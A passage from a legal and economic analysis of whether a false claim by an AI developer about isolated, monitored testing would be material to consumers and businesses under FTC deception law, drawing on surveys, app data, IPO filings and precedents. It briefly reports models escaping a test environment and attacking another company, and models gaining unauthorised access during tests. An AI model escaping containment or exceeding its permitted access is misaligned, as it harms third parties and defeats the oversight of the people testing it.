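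The dollar figure is also less reliable than the market share, because people in an experiment may give less weight to price than they would if they were spending their own money. If each dollar therefore appeared to subtract only 0.025 from utility, willingness to pay would double to $24, but the share at equal prices would still be 65%. A regulator that only has to prove materiality should therefore rely more on the share. The dollar figure would matter more for estimating how much customers had overpaid.

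### The nearest experiments

No published choice experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a precaution against catastrophic risk. The closest concerned how an AI assistant handles the user's own data. Zou, who works at the company Profound, ran it in June 2026 as part of the survey of 1,999 users. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans and could also choose neither. The plans varied in price and in whether staff could read the user's conversations, whether the developer trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

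| Feature of the plan | Willingness to pay per month | Named as main reason for a choice |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | Not applicable | 38% |

These results show that some facts about a developer's conduct can influence people's choices even if the chatbot's answers stay the same. A user cannot tell from a reply whether an employee will later read the conversation, but people valued a promise that no employee would at more than half the price of a typical $20 subscription. A regulator could use this to argue that buyers care about conduct they cannot observe.

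However, there is no sound way to convert these amounts, including the $11.20 for privacy, into a value for containment. Human review threatens users' own privacy, and people valued a ban on it at $15.24 a month for highly sensitive tasks, compared with $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive. Isolating test machines gives a developer's customers no comparable private benefit. People also understand what it means for a stranger to read their messages, but few know what a test environment is.

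Zou also found that users would pay nearly four times as much to avoid human review as to avoid having their data used for training, even though regulators and commentators have focused more on training. Containment could similarly matter a great deal to policymakers and much less to customers. It could also matter more to customers than anyone expects, which is a reason to test it directly.

The nearest evidence about a developer's trustworthiness is more ambiguous. Among people who ranked both brands, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for only 7%. Trust clearly did not decide the market by itself, but the figures cover different groups, so they do not show that people chose a product they trusted less. Zou did not make trustworthiness a feature of the hypothetical plans either, so the experiment cannot estimate how much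 consumers would pay for it.

About 76% of Claude's users placed it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Using the product may build trust, or people who already trust a brand may be more likely to use it. If trust comes mostly from experience, claims about containment are at a disadvantage because customers never experience it.

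A label would give buyers information they could not get by using the product. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could bid for a privacy label that identified AI systems with poor data security. Buying the label removed the risk of a data leak in the next round. The label's closest equivalent for catastrophic risk would be an auditor's certificate about containment. But the privacy label protected its buyer, so a study of containment would need a certificate that gave participants information about the developer without making them safer.

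### Stated choices and real ones

People who choose between hypothetical plans do not have to pay for them. They may choose the responsible-looking option because it makes them feel good or because they think the researchers approve of it. The experiment also shows them a short list of features, while a real customer may look only at the price and a few sample answers.

In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Users may have overstated their concern, or they may not have known enough to act on it, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know had adopted more protective measures, such as using temporary chats and deleting their history. Knowing the policy predicted these measures better than a one-point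 increase in concern on a five-point scale. This does not prove that information changes behaviour, because people who care about privacy may be more likely to look up the policy.

The reason people do nothing matters for a deception case. A false claim is probably immaterial if people know the facts and still do nothing, but if they do nothing because they believed a reassuring claim, their inaction may be a result of the deception. The 18% figure also helps a seller less than it first appears to, because the users who say they have spent money on privacy are a large group if the law is willing to protect a significant minority.

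Researchers can narrow the gap by using real money. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI, asked people the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone who had bid at least the researchers' cost of providing that assistant could buy the subscription at that cost, and anyone who had bid less got nothing.

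This procedure rewards honest bids because the bid does not affect the price. Suppose a subscription is worth £3 to someone and the price turns out to be £2. If they bid £3, they pay £2 and come out £1 ahead. If they bid £1 in the hope of a bargain, they don't get the subscription. If they bid £6 to seem enthusiastic and the price turns out to be £5, they pay £2 more than the subscription is worth to them. The rules are unfamiliar, so the researchers gave people examples and tested their understanding beforehand.

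### A test of the invented claim

A good test would use a control group and real money to measure whether buyers care about the invented claim that the developer tests its most capable models "only in isolated environments under constant monitoring".

The researchers could recruit 8,000 American adults who pay for an AI assistant or expect to start paying within three months. To avoid revealing the subject, their screening questions should cover several kinds of subscription. Most users have no paid plan (in Zou's survey, 32% of ChatGPT users had one), so the researchers should test free users separately. Free users' choices also count under Section 5, but price cannot influence them in the same way.

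Every participant would see a page for the developer's assistant and a page for a rival of similar ability, with the real prices, features and privacy terms. The researchers would randomly assign 2,000 people to each of four versions of the developer's page:

| Group | What the developer's page says about testing |
|---|---|
| Claim | The invented claim, word for word |
| Truth | "We test many of our most capable models in isolated environments, but some test machines are online and go unmonitored for long stretches." |
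| Silence | Nothing |
| Unrelated admission | The invented claim, plus an equally prominent admission about something trivial, such as a delay in replacing the company's accounting software |

The comparison between the claim group and the truth group matters most, because it shows whether buyers would have chosen differently if the developer had told the truth from the start. The researchers should not tell the truth group that the developer lied, because anger about the lie would distort the result. The fourth group reads about a fault in the developer's accounting software, because any admission of a fault might put buyers off. If this group avoids the developer as much as the truth group does, the result has little to do with safety.

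Participants would choose a three-month subscription to either assistant or the equivalent amount in cash, knowing that one in 20 would receive what they chose. After recording the choices, the researchers would tell everyone the truth about the testing and let them choose again before handing anything over, to protect them from losing out because of a false statement. Only the first choice would count in the comparison. The researchers could also use the bidding procedure from *PRISM-X* to estimate the claim's value in dollars.

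The researchers should wait until participants have made their first choice before asking them to explain it, and should begin with an open question. Asking about catastrophic risk earlier would tell participants what to care about. After the open question, the researchers could ask whether participants noticed the sentence about testing and what they thought it meant. Some may have thought it was about the security of their own files. The claim could still be material to those participants, but their choice would have had little to do with catastrophic risk.

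Both sides should agree before the study on how small an effect would be trivial. For example, they might agree that any difference under 4 percentage points is trivial. With 2,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be about 3 points if half of the claim group choose the developer's assistant and the share in the other group is close to half.

| Share choosing the developer in the truth group | Difference from the claim group, with 95% range | What it suggests |
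|---|---|---|
| 42% | 8 points (5 to 11) | Strong support for materiality, if the unrelated admission has little effect |
| 47% | 3 points (0 to 6) | Inconclusive; a larger study is needed |
| 49.5% | 0.5 points (−3 to 3.6) | Good evidence against materiality |

No legal rule sets the threshold at 4 points, and a regulator might demand a lower one. The developer in the earlier calculation would have about 83 million subscribers, and 4 per cent of them is more than three million people. A lower threshold would require a larger study, since halving the margin of error takes about four times as many participants.

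The silence group might choose the developer as often as the group that sees the claim, while the group that sees the truth chooses it less often. The developer would then argue that its claim made no difference, because it could lawfully have said nothing and sold just as many subscriptions. The regulator would reply that buyers already assumed the testing was safe, and that the claim kept them from learning otherwise. The regulator's argument fits the FTC's "but for the deception" test better, but a court might find the case more persuasive if the claim also won more customers than silence did.

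Finally, the study makes the claim much easier to notice than it might be in real life. The test is fair if the developer printed the claim on a sales page. If the claim appeared only in a safety framework, the researchers should add a version of the page that links to the framework and record how many people open it. If the claim changes the choices of 8% of the people who read it, but only 2% of customers follow the link, it would affect fewer than 2 in every 1,000 customers by that route. The developer would call that trivial, and the regulator would need evidence that customers had seen or heard the claim elsewhere, such as in a news report or from a salesperson.

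## How companies sell safety and whether customers switch

People can wrongly predict their own behavior in surveys, so a regulator will also want to know how companies and customers have behaved. A developer that uses safety to win customers presumably thinks they care about it, which is why the FTC can infer materiality from a seller's intent to influence customers. Customers who leave a developer after bad news are more direct evidence, if the news was why they left.

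### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic is the obvious example of a developer that sells safety. It uses the word "safe" when launching models and in its general marketing of Claude. An investment analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* called safety "central to its brand" and warned that failures by AI agents could damage business customers' trust.

This marketing is good evidence that Anthropic thinks buyers want a safe model. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic thinks they care about containment, because a consumer who reads the word "safe" may think of bad medical advice or leaked conversations, not of where the company tests its unreleased models. The same word on a careers page would be very little evidence about customers, because the readers there are possible recruits.

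A developer's internal records could be better evidence than its slogans of whether a safety claim matters to buyers. Companies that sell online often show different versions of a web page to different visitors and compare the number of sign-ups. If a developer had tested its pricing page with and without a sentence about isolated testing, and kept the sentence because more people subscribed, a regulator would have evidence that the developer used the claim to attract buyers and that it worked. If the sentence had made no difference, the developer would have better evidence than Nomi had that customers were indifferent to the claim.

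### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. The opening page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic presents this structure as part of its commitment to safety, but it is also preparing potential shareholders for decisions that could cost them money. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't think safety always pays for itself.

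About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing describe risks, including the possible destruction of humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says these risks could harm its "reputation and brand" as well as its finances.

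Anthropic's warning about damage to its brand does not establish that customers care about safety, though a regulator could treat it as an admission that they do. If Anthropic expects a safety failure to damage its brand, it presumably expects some customers to leave. But the warning covers a whole list of risks, including ordinary ones such as paying for more computing power than Anthropic needs. Its lawyers also have good reason to list every risk, because investors may sue over one that a company left out. And a customer who would leave after a disaster may have had no interest in the company's precautions beforehand.

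Anthropic is more specific about customers when it discusses its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 it rejected a condition that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay buying its products, forgo them, or demand extra protections in their contracts.

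Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns that government attitudes may hurt its ties with customers, which suggests that a principled stand can lose customers. Some businesses may fear for their own government work, whatever they think of autonomous weapons. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company's concern was mostly about its commercial customers. The warning is also fairly conventional, since companies routinely tell investors that government policy could hurt them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) cites a similar passage in SpaceX's filing.

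The prospectus could help a regulator more with the presumption that known falsehoods are material. ABC News reports that Anthropic told investors its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" and that people have got round them. It told customers that Fable 5.2 had "strong" safeguards. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still fail. But if a developer promised customers that its safeguards never failed and told investors that they sometimes did, the prospectus would show that the developer knew its promise was false. The prospectus would not correct the customers' false impression, because very few people read one before subscribing to a chatbot.

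Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models. Mills sees a tension between this and safety, since Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its precautions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company for the prospectus's audience and is playing down how much it would give up for safety. Even if he is right, a developer would still cite the passage about frontier models to argue that its customers pay for capability.

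### Safeguards that customers disliked

Anthropic has also changed its products in response to complaints about safeguards. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that the company was trying to relax some of the protections on its Mythos and Fable models because customers were concerned about how often the models refused requests. Anthropic had also required business customers to let it store their data so that it could monitor for misuse, but it introduced a system that could monitor without storing the data.

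This is better evidence of what customers notice than a general warning to investors, because Anthropic worked to fix the problem. It also suggests that safety is not always a selling point, since a false claim of strong safeguards could drive away customers tired of refusals.

Containment during testing does not make the finished model refuse anything or require customers to hand over data, so the complaints give no reason to think that customers dislike it. The complaints do suggest that customers respond most readily to precautions they encounter while using the product.

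### The weekend when users deleted ChatGPT

The best-documented case of customers reacting to a developer's conduct began on Friday, February 27, 2026, when Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting accounts and moving to Claude, according to Fortune (2026). By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store.

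Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the app-analytics company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's American uninstalls rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month. Most of Lee's other figures are also day-to-day changes, which the table compounds where necessary to show the total change from a fixed starting point.

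| Measure | Baseline | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, US | Daily average, January 28 to February 27 | Up 200% on average, February 28 to March 3 |
| ChatGPT downloads, US | Thursday, February 26 | Down 6% by Sunday |
| ChatGPT daily users, US | Previous week | Down 2% on Sunday |
| Claude downloads, US | Thursday, February 26 | Up 107% by Saturday |
| Claude daily users, US | Thursday, February 26 | Up 27% by Sunday |
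| Claude subscription revenue within the app | Thursday, February 26 | Up 60% by Saturday |

The uninstall figure attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret because Lee does not report how many people normally delete the app. Suppose 1 in 1,000 American users deletes it on an ordinary day, or 4 in 1,000 over four days. If uninstalls tripled, 12 in 1,000 would delete it over four days, and the extra 8 would be less than 1% of users. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using ChatGPT in a browser. Other users may have left later, or cancelled a subscription without deleting the app.

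ChatGPT's daily users in the US fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Sunday's total was only 2% below the previous week's figure. Visits to its website were down 17% from the previous week. Both weekly comparisons are rough because Lee dates the earlier figures to February 23, a Monday, and people who use chatbots for work may visit less on a Sunday.

Claude's percentage gains look large partly because it started small. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as big, so a number of users too small to notice at ChatGPT could greatly increase Claude's audience. The revenue figure is the most useful to a regulator because it shows that people spent money rather than just trying a free app.

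### How long the shift lasted

Apptopia, another analytics company, publishes monthly figures for the seven leading chatbot apps. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, gives each app's share of daily users in the United States:

| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% | About 25% |
| February | 42% | About 4% | About 25% |
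| March | 38.7% | 10% | About 25% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% | About 25% |

Claude's gain therefore lasted at least two months. The boycott's effect on ChatGPT is much less clear. ChatGPT's share fell by about 3.3 percentage points in February, almost entirely before the Pentagon agreement, then by the same amount in March and by only 0.6 points in April. It had been losing an average of 2.5 points a month since August 2025, so the March drop looks like a continuation of an existing decline. Apptopia also found that ChatGPT's downloads rose 8% in March. March is three days longer than February, so this was a drop of only about 2% in downloads per day.

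A product's share of users can also fall without anyone leaving it. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 10 of them start using Claude as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 91%, though it still has all 100 users. Monthly totals don't track individuals, so they can't show how many of Claude's new users stopped using ChatGPT.

Other measures suggest that Claude's growth levelled off sooner. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude's share was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in the middle of the month and 4.3% in early April. Only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude, so the margins of error are wide. The upward trend was barely significant by the usual statistical test, and would not have been if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once. The first survey also took place after the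 boycott had begun, so there is no pre-boycott baseline.

TechRadar (2026) reports figures from Statcounter, which measures each chatbot's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites. Claude's share more than doubled to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April. This measure depends on how often people click links in answers, so a chatbot's share can fall while its number of users rises.

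### Why people may have switched

The timing is good evidence that the news mattered. Uninstalls of ChatGPT almost quadrupled on the day OpenAI announced its agreement, which a gradual improvement in Claude cannot easily explain. One-star reviews of ChatGPT also rose 775% that Saturday. Reviews are easy to write and do not show that anyone stopped using the app, but the increase suggests that people were angry about something specific.

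The boycott is a weaker explanation for Claude's growth as a whole, much of which came earlier. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's app store on January 28 and had reached the twenties by February 22, judging from Lee's account. TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that daily users of Claude's app rose from about 4 million at the start of the year to 5 million at the beginning of February and 11.3 million on March 2. A regulator who measured from January 1 would credit the boycott with growth that came before it.

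EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to an analysis of card transactions by about 28 million American consumers. The number of new subscribers rose fastest from late January through February. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news for part of that time, but the company was also launching products and running a popular marketing campaign, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the dispute.

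Apptopia concluded in its March brief that Claude owed its success mainly to a better product and to campaigns to get people to install the app. But it wrote this before it had data for March, when Claude's daily users rose 167% in a month. In the next brief, its head of research said the jump looked like "a step function, not a trend line". A sudden jump fits the news better than it fits steady product improvement, although a successful launch could also cause one. Anthropic had also recently let people import a chatbot's memory of their earlier conversations, which would have made switching easier for anyone who already wanted to leave ChatGPT.

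Publicity is another possible cause. The dispute put Claude in the headlines, and some people probably downloaded it out of curiosity. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday. Lee dates OpenAI's announcement to the next day, so the first part of the surge cannot have been a reaction to OpenAI's agreement. Those early users may have been supporting Anthropic's refusal, or they may just have heard of Claude for the first time.

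Political motives are harder to separate from concern about safety. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some users also objected to a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group. Someone who left ChatGPT to oppose Trump was responding to OpenAI's conduct but perhaps not to any danger from AI. Comparing uninstalls in Democratic and Republican areas would not separate the two motives, because YouGov found that Democrats are also more likely to call AI's risks very serious.

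The episode nevertheless shows that some chatbot customers care about more than the answers they get, since they changed products because of what a developer agreed to do for someone else. If OpenAI had falsely announced that it had turned the Pentagon down, customers' reaction to the actual agreement would be strong evidence that the lie was material.

That episode was very different from a claim about isolated test machines. Mass surveillance of Americans could affect the users themselves, so part of their concern was for themselves. Most people can also form an opinion about autonomous weapons without technical knowledge. And users could delete the app that weekend without having read, let alone believed, a statement by OpenAI about its safety practices.

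### After OpenAI's July incident

A containment failure is a closer test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). If customers choose developers partly for how well they contain their models, some should have left OpenAI in the following weeks.

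No published usage figures appear to isolate those weeks. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter (July to September), which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion, up 45% from an implied $11.6 billion or so in the previous quarter. That increase does not clearly show that customers left OpenAI in large numbers, because Mowshowitz calls it disappointing growth by Anthropic's standards and says the company struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others.

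Mowshowitz mostly blames the products. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, Fable had the problem with stored data, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Demand may also dip in the summer. The quarterly total is also a rough measure, because it includes three weeks before the disclosure and combines consumers with businesses.

These results show no sign of a large move from OpenAI to Anthropic, but they can't rule out a smaller one. OpenAI might have gained even more customers if the incident had never happened. Small effects are also easy to miss when users come and go all the time. Apptopia put ChatGPT's churn, the rate at which users stop using the app, at 25% in February, the lowest of any app it tracked. The American Bazaar reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users, so a 1% loss would be more than 11 million people and could still go unnoticed amid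 ordinary turnover.

Customers who stayed with OpenAI may not have heard about the incident, or may have seen no safer alternative. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A customer who left OpenAI over containment would have had trouble finding a rival with a clean record. The choice had been much simpler in February, when one company had refused the Pentagon's terms, the other had made a deal, and customers could switch to a free replacement in a few taps.

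Even if many customers had left in July, their departure would not have shown that a particular claim was material. They might have left because the attack frightened them, without having read OpenAI's assurances about testing. To connect their departure to a claim, a regulator would need evidence that they had relied on it. Cancellation forms, which subscription services often use, could provide some. If many customers had cited OpenAI's promise to contain its models as their reason for leaving in late July, their answers would be more useful than any download chart. The developer would hold those records, so a regulator would probably have to demand them in an investigation.

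## Enterprise buyers

A company that builds an AI model into its own software may spend thousands of times as much as a chatbot subscriber, and it often sends suppliers written questions before it signs. The answers create a written record, which consumer purchases rarely do. A regulator might therefore find it easier to prove that a safety claim matters to businesses than to consumers, as long as deception law protects businesses.

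### Businesses as consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices without specifying who must be deceived. Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* contrasts Section 5 with the many consumer laws that cover only individuals or household purchases.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp*, a federal court rejected a finance company's argument that only people buying for personal or household use were consumers (Cole, 2008). Both sides agreed that no court had explicitly decided the question before. The case involved telephone equipment that NorVergence had leased to small businesses and non-profit organisations, promising large savings from a "MATRIX" box that was really a standard device. The finance company, IFC Credit, bought about 800 of the leases and kept demanding payment after NorVergence collapsed, and the FTC sued.

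Cole, a magistrate judge, deferred to the FTC's reading of the statute, which courts no longer have to do after *Loper Bright*. But Cole also thought the statute's text and history supported the FTC, so the conclusion could survive without deference.

The FTC has since won a much larger case about business customers, against Corpay, a fuel card company that says it has more than 200,000 of them. According to Orrick, the FTC accused Corpay of falsely promising fuel discounts and cards without transaction fees. Corpay appealed, and in January the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld a permanent injunction against it.

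Corpay's customers include FedEx and UPS, but most are much smaller. American Banker's *Payments billionaire found to have knowingly deceived customers* reports that the trial judge cited a company study describing them as "fairly unsophisticated". An AI developer would argue that a multinational bank with its own machine-learning team is a different sort of customer.

The bank's expertise would affect how the FTC read the claim. In a case about land sales, the FTC considered the buyers' "sophistication and understanding". A security engineer might expect a few exceptions to the hypothetical developer's promise to test "only" in isolated environments. But the engineer would give "isolated" and "constant monitoring" fairly exact technical meanings, while a consumer might hear only vague reassurance. A false technical claim can therefore influence an expert more than a consumer.

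### The plastic additive

The most useful precedent concerns ECM BioFilms, which sold an additive to plastics manufacturers. From 2009 or 2010 it advertised that plastic containing the additive would fully biodegrade in a landfill within nine months to five years. The experts on both sides of the case agreed that it would not.

The claim resembles a containment claim in two ways. If plastic disappears from landfills sooner, the benefit goes to everyone, not particularly to the manufacturer that paid for the additive. The manufacturer also can't easily check the claim, because the plastic ends up underground long after the sale.

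In January 2015 an FTC administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, found that the claim was material to ECM's customers. Customers had asked about the claim, which ECM had put in various marketing materials. ECM had encouraged customers to use those materials with their own buyers, and some did. One of them, Island Plastic Bags, made about 10 million bags that carried the claim. Chappell considered this evidence enough to prove materiality without any legal presumption.

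The customers' questions would be the easiest part of this evidence to look for in an AI case. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Answering Brief* (2015), which the agency's staff wrote for ECM's appeal, lists more than 30 inquiries, many of them about how long the plastic would take to break down. It also quotes ECM's chief executive telling a client, "Lots of people get hung up on how long." ECM replied that the judge had cited only four questions, although the company had about 300 customers.

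A regulator could search an AI developer's sales correspondence in the same way. If dozens of banks had asked whether the developer isolated its tests, and its sales staff had answered with the invented claim, the file would look much like ECM's. If nobody had asked, the developer would have some evidence that buyers were indifferent, though customers do not always ask about what a supplier has already told them.

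The manufacturers cared about biodegradation largely because their own customers did. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Appeal Brief* (2015) argued that ECM was really selling the ability to advertise plastic as biodegradable. Down to Earth, a grocery chain in Hawaii, printed the claim of biodegradation in nine months to five years on its bags.

A business that resells a product has a private reason to care about a benefit that mostly goes to other people, which avoids much of the free-rider problem. A software company that builds on a frontier model may have no interest in catastrophic risk but may still want the developer's assurance about isolated testing, because a government department it sells to has asked for one. If that assurance is misleading, the developer could also be responsible when the software company repeats it. Chappell held ECM liable for giving its customers the means to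 mislead others.

ECM argued that its customers wanted biodegradable plastic but did not care how fast it broke down. Chappell accepted that biodegradability mattered to them. But the only claims he had found false were about how fast the plastic broke down and about tests proving it, so he looked for evidence that those claims mattered. By the same reasoning, evidence that executives value "AI safety" would not prove that they care about isolated test machines.

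FTC staff suggested a way around this problem. They argued that people understand "biodegradable" to include how fast a product breaks down, so anyone who cares about the word cares about the rate. A regulator could similarly argue that business buyers understand a "safe" model to be one that was tested in isolation. It would need evidence of this, since many buyers may think of data security instead.

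The analogy is weakest on the product's purpose. Manufacturers had little reason to buy the additive unless it made plastic biodegrade, whereas companies buy language models to write code or answer customers. A containment claim could still be material, because Chappell applied the rule that a claim has to be "*an* important factor" and need not be the main one. But a regulator could not infer that containment was important from the nature of the product alone.

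ECM appealed on materiality, but the full Commission upheld the finding on the nine-month-to-five-year claim in October 2015, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *FTC Strikes Again* (2015). In its opinion, the FTC treated the deception as more serious because customers could not "readily judge for themselves" whether the claims were true.

ECM then went to a federal appeals court and lost again. In *ECM Biofilms, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Stranch (2017) noted that the company was challenging only one of the three claims the Commission had found deceptive and no longer disputed the evidence against its timing claim. The appeal is therefore much weaker authority on what business customers care about than the agency's own decisions.

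### Schools and hospitals

Evolv Technologies sold schools an AI-based scanner for detecting weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanner's ability to tell weapons from harmless belongings, and that the scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. A 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanner and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Sayyed includes the case among recent actions over what AI products can do, and considers ordinary deception law sufficient for express claims like these.

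Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals software that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

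Both cases settled without a court ruling on whether the claims were material. Their materiality would have been hard to dispute, because a school buys a weapons scanner to find weapons and a hospital needs to know how often a summary of a patient's condition is wrong.

The settlements do help with the question of whose safety counts. An institution cannot be physically injured, so when it buys a safe product, it is protecting other people. A school district protects its pupils from stabbings, and a hospital company protects its patients from receiving the wrong drug. These people are in the institution's care, and it may have to pay if they are harmed. A bank has no such responsibility for strangers whom an escaped model might injure.

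The cancellation right could also have produced useful evidence. If many eligible schools had cancelled after learning about the scanner's limits, that would have suggested that the claims had influenced them. Decisions to stay would have been harder to interpret, since replacing a scanner costs money and takes time.

### State laws on business buyers

State laws vary in how far they protect businesses. Florida's attorney general joined the FTC in a 2018 suit over mailers that warned businesses they could be fined for not displaying certain posters. According to Venable (2020), the complaint defined small businesses as consumers. Massachusetts has a separate provision for suits between businesses. In Texas, a business can sue under the main deception statute only if its assets are below $25 million, but the attorney general still acted over software sold to large hospitals.

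California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers only individuals who buy for personal, family or household purposes. The state's unfair competition law is broader, but courts have barred companies from suing under it over contracts that do not involve the public or individual consumers.

Private plaintiffs suing under New York's consumer protection statute must show that the conduct was consumer-oriented, meaning that it affects consumers generally. A small firm that buys the same chatbot plan as everyone else might meet this test, but a bank that negotiates its own contract probably would not. A false safety claim can therefore be material to the bank even if the bank cannot sue under the statute.

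### What purchasing departments mean by safety

Surveys of technology executives use the word "safety" loosely, and investors have paid for some of the best-known ones. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in late 2024. Asked why they switched models, 46% cited "security and safety considerations", 44% cited price and 42% cited performance. Differences of two to four points are too small to establish a ranking in a sample this size. The first option also combines security with safety, so respondents worried about leaked files and those worried about human extinction would have chosen the same answer.

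Respondents to Menlo's mid-2025 survey of about 150 technical decision-makers gave more weight to performance. Only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, while most had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. This suggests that a safety claim may influence a company's first choice of supplier more than its renewals.

The word has at least four meanings in purchasing:

| Meaning of "safety" | A typical question to the supplier | Who would suffer |
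|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Who can read our files, and will you train on them? | The buyer and its customers |
| Reliability | How often is the answer wrong? | The buyer and the people it serves |
| Harmful output | Could the model abuse our customers or give them dangerous advice? | The buyer's users and its reputation |
| Catastrophic risk | How do you isolate and monitor your most capable models? | Everyone |

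A survey would have to ask about these separately. It should also ask which supplier an executive would choose, because the factor ranked last can still decide between two close bids. Suppose a company scores bids out of 100, with 10 points for the developer's safety practices. The invented developer gets 9 of those points and wins by 82 to 79. If it had told the truth about its test machines, it would have got 3 points and lost by 76 to 79. Its claim was material to that purchase, even though performance and price counted for far more.

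Scoring sheets of this kind would be better evidence than a survey because they record real decisions. Procurement documents deal mostly with the first three meanings. An ordinary security questionnaire covers encryption, staff access and past breaches, and may also cover whether the supplier trains its models on customers' data.

The federal government's rules have a similar emphasis. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to use contract terms that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Its December 2025 guidance on language models told agencies to obtain documents such as model or system cards, mainly to check that the models are truthful and politically neutral. An official might therefore read a developer's statement about isolated testing only while checking for truthfulness and neutrality. A regulator would still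 have to show that the statement affected the contract award.

Some government customers may prefer fewer restrictions on how they use AI models, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. But a military buyer could still want the developer to keep its test models off the internet.

Insurers could provide unusually clear evidence that safety claims matter by charging less to companies whose AI supplier isolates and monitors its tests. But some of the industry has moved towards refusing the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers write general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. An insurer that excludes all such claims doesn't need to ask how a developer tests its models.

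Developers' standard contracts also restrict the customer's behaviour more than the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic require business customers to follow a usage policy, which might forbid using a model for weapons development. A clause requiring the developer to follow a named version of its own frontier safety framework would be much better evidence of materiality, especially if the customer had given up a discount to get it.

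### Agents on a company's own systems

Containment and monitoring may matter more directly to a company that lets AI agents work on its own systems. An agent with access to a customer database could delete records or send them to the wrong person, and the company itself would suffer the damage.

Monitoring during testing is one way for a developer to discover that a model ignores its limits. If nobody watches the tests for long stretches, the developer may miss this behaviour and sell the model anyway. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing the customer $2 million of damage, for an expected loss of $10,000. If proper monitoring would have let the developer find and fix half of these faults, the monitoring is worth $5,000 a year even to a customer who cares only about its own losses. That is 5% of the price of a $100,000 contract.

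Isolation is different because it stops a model under test from reaching other people's computers, and a company can be harmed whichever developer it buys from. Buying from a different developer would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's models in July. Isolation would give a developer's own customers a private benefit mainly if the test machines shared a network with the systems that hold those customers' data.

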